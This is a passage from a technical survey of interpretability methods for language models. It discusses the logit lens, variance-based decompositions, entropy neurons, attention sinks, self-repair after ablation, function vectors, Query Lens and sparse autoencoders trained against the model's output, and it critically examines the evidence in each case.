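Line lengths give a clearer example. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven passages with lines of limited width. Continuing them requires tracking line length, and the model broke its lines at about the right place. Yet the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the length of a line in one passage, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The model therefore represents line length in a form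 that affects its behaviour but doesn't appear in the lens, and also represents it along lens directions when a question requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar separation for verb tense. They built a probe for the past tense and removed its lens component. On real past-tense sentences, the probe's reading rose by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When they told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, the lens reading for "past" rose but the probe's reading barely changed.

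In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens that the unaltered model ranked among its ten most likely next words, so that it could still produce those words. Even with the widest band of layers, performance stayed at or near normal on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammaticality, picking the odd one out, and finding answers in a given passage. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, accuracy fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies, trivia, simple ciphers and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

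Removing the ten lens directions damaged some abilities much more than others. The tasks that survived may still rely partly on lens directions, because the model kept all the others, including those for its most likely next words. On a multiple-choice question, those words probably include the answer letters.

The result can depend on the layer as well as the task. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that each implied something without naming it. One, for example, implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing the lens direction for "France" in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. When asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, however, the model wrongly named France about five times as often as it did with the direction intact. Removing the direction in later layers made the model less likely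 to write "France" in either task. A researcher who tested only the naming task in the earlier layers would have concluded that the direction did almost nothing.

### Guda's four parts

Guda studied 18 open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. The method starts from the unembedding row of the token that the model goes on to predict, and splits the activation at the last position of a prompt into four orthogonal parts:

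- P is the component along that unembedding row, so it has one dimension.
- D is what lies along the top principal components of the activations after P has gone. On short-answer prompts it has about 4 dimensions.
- S is what lies along the next set of principal components, about 10 on the same prompts.
- F is everything else, which is more than 99 per cent of the dimensions.

Guda describes D and S as "prediction-proximal" and F as "prediction-distal", but these names are misleading. Only P uses the unembedding. PCA selects D and S by how much they vary between prompts, and the procedure does not require them to lie closer to the unembedding than F does. The paper does not establish whether D and S point towards competing tokens. Comparing D, S and F therefore mainly compares high-variance parts with low-variance parts.

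P is the part relevant to whether the output direction has much variance. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the average angle between P's direction and the main variance axes was between 84° and 87°, depending on the prompts. At the final layer, it fell to 73° on short-answer prompts. The paper proposes that models keep the prediction separate from other variation to protect it from interference.

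Chance could produce much the same angles. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically lies about 89° from any one axis and about 87° from the space that ten axes span. Guda did not repeat the analysis with a random direction in place of the unembedding row. The angles show that the main variance axes are a poor way to find the output direction, but they don't show that training caused the separation.

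### A large effect far from the readout

Guda then altered each part once, about an eighth of the way through the model, and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. Guda scrambled F by shuffling its coordinates and flipping their signs at random, which keeps its length, and rotated D and S randomly, each within its own few dimensions. The table gives averages over the ten instruction-tuned models.

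| Change | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Scramble F | 2.846 |
| Rotate D | 0.052 |
| Halve F | 0.047 |
| Rotate S | 0.038 |
| Halve D | 0.010 |
| Halve S | 0.005 |
| Halve P | 0.001 |

Scrambling F had about 55 times the effect of rotating D, but F has thousands of dimensions and D has about four. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, dividing each divergence by the number of dimensions gives about 0.0007 for F and 0.013 for D, so D has nearly 19 times the effect per dimension. This is only a rough comparison because the divergences from individual dimensions don't simply sum to the total, but the paper also attributes F's large effect to its size rather than to any individual dimension.

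Some of F's effect may come from damage that has little to do with the information in it. PCA finds differences between prompts, so the average activation mostly stays in F. A few coordinates of this average can be very large and nearly the same on every input. Scrambling F moves these large values to other coordinates, which gives later layers an activation they would not normally receive. Scrambling only F's deviations from its average would show how much of the 2.846 nats depends on information that differs between prompts.

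An eighth of the way through the model, the later layers have yet to compute most of the prediction, so P's effect may be tiny because there is little along P to remove. At the final layer, P determines the predicted token's logit by definition. Halving F also has less effect than its size suggests, probably because the normalization before the next layer divides out most of the change in length.

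Later layers largely reversed the single rotation of D. In the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, D had returned to within 2° of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Guda therefore repeated the rotations at about 70 per cent of the depth, applying them at every step while the models continued 80 story openings. The comparison included the highest-variance directions within F and a random set of 12 directions.

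| Part rotated | Unchanged tokens before the first difference | Different kind of reply | Incoherent reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (12 dimensions) | 1.17 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S (16 dimensions) | 5.63 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest-variance part of F (33–51 dimensions) | 6.52 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random (12 dimensions) | most of the four | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Writing advice instead of a story would be an example of a different kind of reply. In this experiment, the part with the most variance had the largest and earliest effect. Variance matters when an intervention acts on activations at their natural size, because rotating a high-variance part moves the activation further. Guda did not equalize the distances, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models are also more sensitive to D for a given distance.

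Another set of directions inside F had a much more severe effect. Guda ran PCA on how F changed from one generated token to the next and rotated the resulting directions, 64 in nine models and 10 in Mistral 7B. This made the replies incoherent in 92.3 per cent of cases. Replacing all of F with its value from one token earlier also changed every reply within the first two tokens.

These directions vary a lot as a model writes, even though they vary little across the last tokens of different prompts. Whether a direction counts as high-variance therefore depends on the texts and positions used to compute the variance. A PCA fitted only to the last token of each prompt can miss directions that the model needs to write the rest of its answer.

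### Keeping only GPT-2's main components

Salfati tested whether the highest-variance directions are enough on their own by projecting the 768-dimensional activations at layers 3 to 8 of the smallest GPT-2 onto their top principal components, discarding the rest, and measuring perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. The last column shows the extra prediction loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new perplexity to the original.

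| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Extra loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Salfati fitted the components to only 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on only 16 held-out samples, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, sampling error is very unlikely to account for a 73-fold increase in perplexity.

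The variance percentages make the result look more surprising than it is. After layer 3, two components held 90 per cent of the variance, and they probably reflect the outlier dimensions that also distort lens readouts on GPT-2. Keeping eight components preserves only about half of the remaining variance. But the outliers don't fully explain the result, because perplexity still triples when 256 components are kept, which preserves about 99 per cent of the variance outside the top two.

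The experiment shows that the main components are not sufficient. Testing whether they are necessary would require removing them and keeping the other 760. The experiment also doesn't identify which of the discarded directions matter, because it removes hundreds of them at once.

Salfati explains the result with the formula that importance equals variance times sensitivity. Adding noise equal to 1 per cent of the activation's length changed the output by roughly the same amount whichever of the 768 components it was added along. Salfati concludes that importance is spread widely, but the formula implies the opposite. If sensitivity is uniform, importance is proportional to variance, so the top eight components should hold about 95 per cent of it and the projection should have done little harm.

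The effect of adding a little noise along one direction at a time evidently doesn't predict the effect of removing many directions completely. Normalization may absorb much of the variation along the outlier dimensions, so their large variance has less effect than the formula predicts. Removing 760 directions together can also do more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

The study's other comparison adds little to the projection experiment. At layer 15 of Mistral 7B, the 128 highest-variance directions overlapped by only 4 per cent with the 128 directions that best predicted the last layer's output. On the usual measure, two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3 per cent. The statistical method used to find the predictive directions also removes differences in variance by rescaling, so it does not favour high-variance directions.

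### Effect per direction and total effect

All three studies are evidence against using variance alone to judge which parts of a representation affect behaviour. In Claude, swapping the part with about 93 per cent of a concept vector's variance brought the new word into the top five only 5 per cent of the time. GPT-2 predicted text poorly when only 95 per cent of the variance was kept. In Guda's experiment, scrambling the part with the least variance per dimension had the largest effect.

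Gurnee and colleagues' results seem to favour a small set of directions, while the other two studies show large effects from the many directions outside such a set. Suppose a step of length one along one direction produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, and the same step along any of 4,000 other directions produces 0.001. If the effects add up without interacting, a step of length one spread evenly across the 4,000 directions still produces 0.001 nats, so the single direction has 20 times the effect at equal length.

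A step of length one along each of the 4,000 directions at once moves the activation about 63 units in total and produces a divergence of about 4 nats, 200 times that of the single direction. This reverses the answer from the comparison at equal length, even though the model is the same. The swaps in Claude resemble the equal-length comparison, while scrambling F resembles the intervention on all 4,000 directions.

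Salfati found uniform sensitivity, while lens directions in Claude were amplified tenfold. These findings seem to conflict, but they come from different models and measures, and both could hold even in the same model. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as storing features along overlapping directions. Principal components must be at right angles and can't outnumber the dimensions, so each component may mix many features, and averaging over such mixtures hides differences in sensitivity.

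Measuring sensitivity only along the axes can miss both the direction with the largest effect and a direction with none. Suppose G is a 2×2 sensitivity matrix whose entries are all 1, and the effect of a step δ is δᵀGδ. A step of length one along either axis has an effect of 1, so sensitivity looks uniform. But a step of the same length along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 2, and one along (0.71, −0.71) has no effect.

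The right measure depends on the claim. The matched swaps measured the size of the effect for a given distance, which is what matters when choosing a direction for steering. Showing that a few directions explain the model's behaviour requires discarding everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives, as Salfati did for principal components. In the middle layers of Claude, the roughly 25 lens directions active at a time explained at most 10 per cent of the activation's variance beyond what random directions did. The same test for the lens would keep only the part of each activation that lies along its active directions. The line-length results suggest that the model would then lose track of where to break its lines, even if it could still name the country whose currency is the yen.

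## Effects that a direct projection to logits misses

In the three-token example, a direction with no weight in the unembedding could still change the answer because a later unit responded to it. Several kinds of component in trained models work this way. Conversely, some attention heads seem to raise a word's logit strongly, but later layers cancel most of what they write.

### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

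A few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small have unusually large output weights, yet projecting those weights through the unembedding shows almost no change in the gaps between logits. Training penalizes large weights, so weights that did nothing should have shrunk. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these "entropy neurons" affect the output. (Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens.) The path has five steps:

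1. The neuron becomes active and adds its output vector to the residual stream.
2. That vector lies almost entirely along directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, so it hardly changes any logit directly.
3. It makes the residual-stream vector longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number.
4. The division shrinks everything else in the vector, and with it the gaps between logits.
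5. The softmax then gives flatter probabilities in the same order.

Suppose the final vector has length 10 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens, which correspond to probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. A neuron then adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The total length rises to 14.1, so the final normalisation reduces the logits to 2.8, 1.4 and 0. The top token is unchanged, but its probability falls to 77 per cent.

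Stolfo and colleagues found the ignored directions with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value, the factor by which the matrix scales a vector along that direction. In GPT-2 small, the singular values drop to nearly zero around the 755th of 768, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions.

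One experiment tested the role of normalization by setting each neuron to its mean activation on 25,600 tokens of web text and measuring the change in prediction loss, once with the normalization divisor free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with a fixed divisor was only a small fraction of the total. The logits are an exact sum of contributions only when the divisor is fixed, so the usual way of dividing them up misses the effect these neurons have by changing the divisor.

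The largest ablation effect came from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 inputs, each a 100-token passage repeated once. The model becomes very confident in the second copy because it can copy from the first. When they capped one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, because the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, lowering confidence slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

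Derivatives can miss this path too. Adding a perpendicular component of 1 to a vector of length 10 lengthens it by only 0.05, and the length's rate of change is zero when that component is zero. The neuron's direction would therefore appear not to matter if sensitivity were measured while the neuron was inactive.

Entropy neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 7B ablating them rarely changed the top token. But *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that when a prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training, ablating entropy neurons switched the model between relying on the prompt and relying on its training more often than ablating 100 random sets of neurons did. Rescaling logits can't change which token ranks first, so some of these neurons probably do more than adjust confidence.

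### Attention sinks in the weakest directions

Directions that have little effect on the logits through the unembedding are also useful earlier in the model. An attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens always add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to copy must still put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on the marker at the beginning of the text. Researchers call a token used this way an attention sink. What the head copies from the sink should disturb the prediction as little as possible, so a vector along these directions suits the purpose.

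Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found such a vector in Meta's Llama 2 models. He calls a direction "dark" if it is among the 5 per cent with the smallest singular values, which is 256 of the 5,120 directions in the 13B model. In that model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long and almost completely dark vector at the position of the opening marker. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers erase it.

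Cancedda removed sets of directions from the activations and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. When he filtered the output of the layer 3 MLP, the loss stayed poor even if he kept 95 per cent of the directions and dropped only the dark ones. Two further experiments located the cause:

- He exchanged the filtered components with those at the same position in another prompt. The opening marker has the same activation in every prompt, so the exchange left it intact, and the dark directions no longer made a special difference.
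- He filtered only the activation at the opening marker, and the sharp loss from dropping the dark directions returned.

The dark directions therefore matter mainly because the attention sink depends on them. When Cancedda removed the layer 3 content that is dark for both the unembedding and the input embedding, the model wrote "1969" over and over in one sample. Removing a random 5 per cent of directions left the text mostly readable.

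Cancedda also kept the dark directions and removed the next-weakest quarter of the spectrum after layer 12. The loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Discarding directions in order of their weight in the unembedding, weakest first, would therefore do little harm at that layer, except for the weakest 5 per cent. The direction with by far the largest singular value mostly reflects how common each token is, so it would rank first even though it carries little information about any particular prompt. He tested only Llama 2 models without instruction tuning, and other models may implement sinks differently.

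### Heads whose output later heads erase

Direct logit attribution assigns each component a share of the answer's logit. For a component with output c, the share of the gap between tokens A and B is

(w_A − w_B) · c / s

where w_A and w_B are the tokens' unembedding rows, with the learned constants of the final normalization folded in, and s is the normalization divisor from the ordinary run. The calculation is exact as a description of what c adds to the sum. It becomes misleading if one takes it as the component's effect on the answer, because a later component may respond to c by writing the opposite.

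Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found later attention heads erasing an earlier head's output in a four-layer transformer. They measured how much of a head's output b remains in a residual-stream vector a with the ratio a·b / ‖b‖², which is 1 if all of b is present and 0 if none is. For one first-layer head, the ratio was about 1 until the third layer's attention, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 per cent of the first-layer head's output. When the researchers withheld that output from what the six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads had been erasing the output in response to it, not by coincidence.

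Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom". Direct logit attribution gives a first-layer head a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head 300 random, unrelated inputs, its score stayed the same, while the scores of other high-scoring heads changed severely, so the head did not derive the answer from the prompt.

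This test doesn't fully support their conclusion that the head doesn't directly contribute to the prediction, because a head that favours "bottom" on every input could still help the model predict "bottom" here. The erasure makes that less likely, since on ordinary text the six heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the attributed contribution on average. A direct test would be to ablate the head, let the erasing heads respond and check whether the model still predicts "bottom".

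### Later layers that compensate for an ablation

Erasure also makes ablation effects smaller than direct attribution would suggest. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit for "Rome" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, whereas direct attribution gives the head an effect of 1.

A later attention layer can also contribute more after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. In one of their examples from Chinchilla, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. In the middle layers, the Hydra effect and the reduction in erasure by MLPs together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly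 switches off parts of a network during training and was one proposed explanation for the compensation.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on prompts that ask for facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, replacing each head's output with its output on another text. They define

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

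If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many later-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B, where no later attention or MLP could compensate.

The final normalization explains those cases. If s and s′ are its divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

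change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · (change in direct effect)

Removing a head usually shortens the residual-stream vector, so s′ is smaller than s and every remaining contribution grows. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, removing it would leave 14.5 without rescaling. If s/s′ is 1.02, rescaling raises this to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. The size of this artefact depends on what one measures. If the same head adds 0.5 to a gap of 2 between the logits of the top two tokens, rescaling restores only 0.03 of it.

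Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that when a head is ablated, normalization offsets 30 per cent of its direct effect on average. Much of the remaining repair comes from a small number of neurons that normally erase part of the head's output and stop when the head is ablated. In Llama 7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron offset 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases tested. Both the neurons involved and the amount of repair vary from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the model predicts the correct token better without the head. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

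For someone who wants to change behaviour by removing a component, ablation is more relevant than the direct effect because it measures what the model loses without that component. To keep changes in the normalization scale from distorting this measurement, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the scale or avoiding zero ablation, which changed it most. But freezing the scale would also make an entropy neuron look unimportant, so it is worth running the ablation both with and without freezing.

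### Function vectors

A direction may carry an instruction for later layers instead of a word to output. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a language model can usually give its opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the activations that carry the task from the examples to the last token. They copied the average output of one attention head at a time in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, into prompts with scrambled examples and measured how far this restored the right answer. They then added up the average outputs of the ten most effective heads to get a function vector for each task.

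Adding the vector about a third of the way through GPT-J made the model perform the task without examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only questions that the model could answer when given examples.

Projecting the vector for forming plurals through the unembedding gives plural nouns such as "cards" and "stocks", but projecting the one for translating English into French gives meaningless fragments. Todd and colleagues tested whether the projected words account for the vectors' effect. For each task, they used gradient descent to build a new vector whose projection matched the original's, either on its top 100 tokens or on all roughly 50,000 tokens, and compared the effects of intervening with each vector.

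| Task | Accuracy with the original | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital of a country | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors matched their target distributions closely, with a KL divergence below 0.015 in every case, but average accuracy fell from 52 per cent to 17 per cent with the top 100 tokens and to 33 per cent with all tokens. Two vectors can therefore have nearly the same readout and very different effects. The top-100 result is more worrying for anyone who interprets a direction from its list of top words.

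The loss with all tokens has several possible causes. Two vectors can have nearly the same readout but differ a lot along directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, and later layers may respond to those differences. The final normalization also divides out a vector's length, so the readout doesn't determine how long the rebuilt vector should be, and the wrong length alone could make it steer badly.

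The vectors' effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. A vector that simply promoted the answer's words should also have worked there, so the drop is better evidence that the vectors work through the layers after them.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extended the comparison to 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf built each vector from the difference between average activations with and without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. In only three did the lens find the answer while steering failed. Steering counted as successful above 10 per cent accuracy, and the lens only had to rank the answer among its top ten tokens. Even vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy projected to incoherent words,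 unlike most of the vectors in GPT-J.

The comparison has a weakness, because the lens was applied to activations from before steering, which may not have contained the answer yet. Nadaf therefore also applied the lens after steering. The answer then became much easier to read in Mistral's intermediate layers, but hardly any easier in those of Llama and Gemma on the tasks in question, although steering worked equally well.

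Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps between steering and reading. This lens could rescale each coordinate and add a constant, but it couldn't mix coordinates, so it would have failed on the earlier example in which Rome lies along (1, 0) and its unembedding row along (0, 1). A full tuned lens might still find the answer. A small nonlinear probe found it in 5 of the 10 cases.

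### Adding the effects of later modules

Including the later layers in the projection can recover some of these effects. The Jacobian lens does this with an average over many texts. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., ICML 2026) instead computes the response on a particular reference input, and applies this to the features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder direction v, which it adds to the residual stream.

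If A and M are the Jacobians of the attention and the MLP in one later layer, that layer turns a small step v into

(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv

where I is the identity matrix. The logit lens keeps only v. The term Av is the attention's response, Mv is the MLP's response to the original step, and MAv is the MLP's response to what the attention added. Query Lens multiplies such factors for all later layers and then applies W_U to the result. A second version works backwards from the encoder direction to the input embeddings, and lists the tokens that would activate the feature most.

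For one feature in GPT-2 small, the logit lens gives an incoherent list that includes "soDeliveryDate" and "Haram", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo". Lee and colleagues had a language model rate how coherent such lists were, and Query Lens scored higher in all four models tested. But coherence is weak evidence, because the tuned lens also made shuffled weights look meaningful.

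A steering test gives better evidence. Lee and colleagues set each feature to several strengths on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. The output score is the share of these tokens that appear in a lens's top 25. The input score is the same share for the tokens that activate the feature most strongly in real sentences.

| Model | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens | Input score, logit lens | Input score, Query Lens |
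|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

Input scores improved greatly, but output scores, which bear on steering, improved only modestly, and their 95 per cent intervals overlap for the two largest models. The gain in output scores was greatest in early layers, where more modules lie between the feature and the output, but those layers also had the lowest scores. Even with the later modules included, the list missed about 85 to 90 per cent of the tokens that steering promoted most. One likely reason is that Query Lens relies on derivatives, while steering makes large changes. A baseline set the feature's activation to a fixed value and compared the logits with those at its original value. It came close to Query Lens on the output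 score, but the best fixed value differed between models.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a rank-64 matrix that predicts the later layer's response to features from the earlier one. Matrices with the same later layer had similar column spaces, while those with different later layers mostly did not. However, the column space contains the responses, so the result shows that each layer writes into its own subspace. Testing what a layer reads would require comparing the row spaces.

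## Sparse dictionaries trained against the model's output

Query Lens follows an existing feature through the later layers. Researchers can also use those layers when training the dictionary that supplies the features. Dictionaries trained this way preserve the model's output much better for the same number of features, but there is less evidence that their individual features describe the model's computation more faithfully.

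### What the standard objective rewards

For each activation h, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes feature strengths z, most of which are zero, and the decoder adds up the matching directions from its dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = D z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction. The standard training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

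The first term penalizes the squared reconstruction error, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token.

Neither term depends on the model's output. Suppose a feature points at right angles to all others and is active on a share p of tokens, always with strength s. The loss is lowest when the SAE gives it a strength of s − λ/2, and including it then lowers the average loss by p(s − λ/2)². With λ = 1, including a feature of strength 10 lowers the loss 361 times as much as including an equally common feature of strength 1, even if only the weaker one affects the model's answer. The SAE therefore uses its features to represent directions with high variance.

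*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) adds that a larger dictionary can split one feature into several more specific ones. Splitting lowers the squared error whether or not the model treats the more specific cases differently.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two SAEs with the same squared error and sparsity can preserve different information. For example, if one SAE distorts the first coordinate of an activation and the other distorts the second by the same amount, only the first SAE harms a readout of the first coordinate.

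### How much the errors change the output

Researchers measure the effect of a reconstruction error by replacing h with ĥ and running the rest of the model. In early tests on GPT-2 small's residual stream, this substitution produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of a random error of the same length. The SAEs seemed to be losing the information that most affected the model's output.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later found that the comparison was too harsh on SAEs. The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random vectors drawn to match the covariance of real activations. At layer 6, these errors changed the output about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied considerably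 between layers. SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size. But errors of equal size can still differ severalfold in their effect on the output, so squared error remains a poor measure of how well an SAE preserves behaviour.

According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and over 90 per cent of the vector's length.

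### Training on the final output

Braun and colleagues train the SAE end to end. They insert ĥ at layer ℓ, run the remaining layers with the model's weights fixed, and minimize

KL divergence between the original and new outputs + λ Σ z_i

A reconstruction error no longer adds to the loss if it has no effect on the model's output. The loss also includes indirect effects, because the reconstruction passes through all the later layers.

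A second version of the loss also matches the later activations. The table compares both versions with the standard SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary started with 46,080 features, and Braun and colleagues chose dictionaries with similar increases in prediction loss.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
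| Output KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output KL and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed about 40 per cent as many active features as the standard one, and fewer than half as many at layers 2 and 10, for roughly similar losses. With equal numbers of active features, both new versions raised the prediction loss less than 45 per cent as much as the standard SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but extra resources don't explain the gain, because the standard SAE hardly improved with twice the data or a larger dictionary.

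### The right output by a different route

A dictionary trained only to match the model's output can preserve that output while changing how the model computes it. Suppose the logit for "Rome" is the sum of two units in a later layer, and their values in the original run are 3 and 1. A reconstruction that changes them to 0 and 4 gives the same logit and a KL divergence of zero. A researcher who studied the model with this reconstruction inserted would wrongly conclude that only the second unit contributed to the logit in the original run.

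Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem. The pure KL version moved activations in every later layer much further from their original values than the standard SAE did. Two training runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features, so many dictionaries can apparently produce nearly the same output.

Their second version discourages such detours by adding

β/(L − ℓ) · Σ ‖ĥ_k − h_k‖²

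where the sum runs over later layers k, and ĥ_k is the activation there after the reconstruction has replaced the original at layer ℓ. In the example, the change from (3, 1) to (0, 4) adds a squared error of 18, so the detour is no longer free. In GPT-2 small, this version kept the activations in later layers almost as close to the originals as the standard SAE did, and its features were similar across seeds. That stability may not carry over to other settings, since *Aligned Training* (2026) notes that SAEs trained with different seeds often end up with qualitatively different dictionaries.

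The added term measures squared error, so it can again reward features that matter little to the output, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge. It also compares activations only on ordinary text. Two dictionaries could match on such text and still give different predictions about the effect of changing a feature.

### A short fine-tuning recovers much of the gain

Most of the improvement doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and switched to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

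½ (squared error + α · KL), with α = squared error / KL

Recomputing α for every batch gives the two terms equal weight. The fine-tuning cut the SAEs' extra prediction loss by 20 to 50 per cent. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and had not fully converged.

A much smaller correction still captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Karvonen restricted the change in the SAE's weights to rank 2, so the feature directions could shift only within one shared two-dimensional plane. Adding a small trained layer after the SAE captured about 60 per cent of the benefit, but adding one to an SAE that was already fine-tuned brought almost no further improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected fault. A large gain in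 preserved behaviour therefore doesn't imply that the SAE has found a new and better set of features.

### Choosing the scale of each direction

Rescaling the activations before looking for features takes the output into account with less compute. For example, one could train an SAE directly on the logits. If the unembedding multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared-error loss as an equal error along the second.

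*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) tests whether this weighting helps an SAE find the right features. It uses artificial data with known features to compare logits with coordinates that contain the same information without the scaling. The scores below are average cosine similarities between the learned and true directions.

| Where the data are sums of a few features | SAE trained on logits | SAE trained without the scaling |
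|---|---|---|
| Before the scaling | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| In the logits | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Logit space is therefore the better place to look for features only if they are sparse there, and nobody knows in advance whether they are in a real language model. On three language models, SAEs trained on logits reconstructed the logits better in 17 of 18 settings, while SAEs trained without the scaling reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18. Each kind was better at roughly what it was trained to do, so these results don't show which kind found the model's own features.

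The Local Interaction Basis scales directions by their effect on the next layer instead. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start at the last layer, where they use PCA alone, and work backwards. They transform each earlier layer in two steps:

1. They run PCA on the activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the others to a variance of 1.
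2. They compute the Jacobian from these coordinates to the next layer's features on many inputs, stack the results into one matrix, and find its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors become the new directions. They drop those with singular values near zero and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

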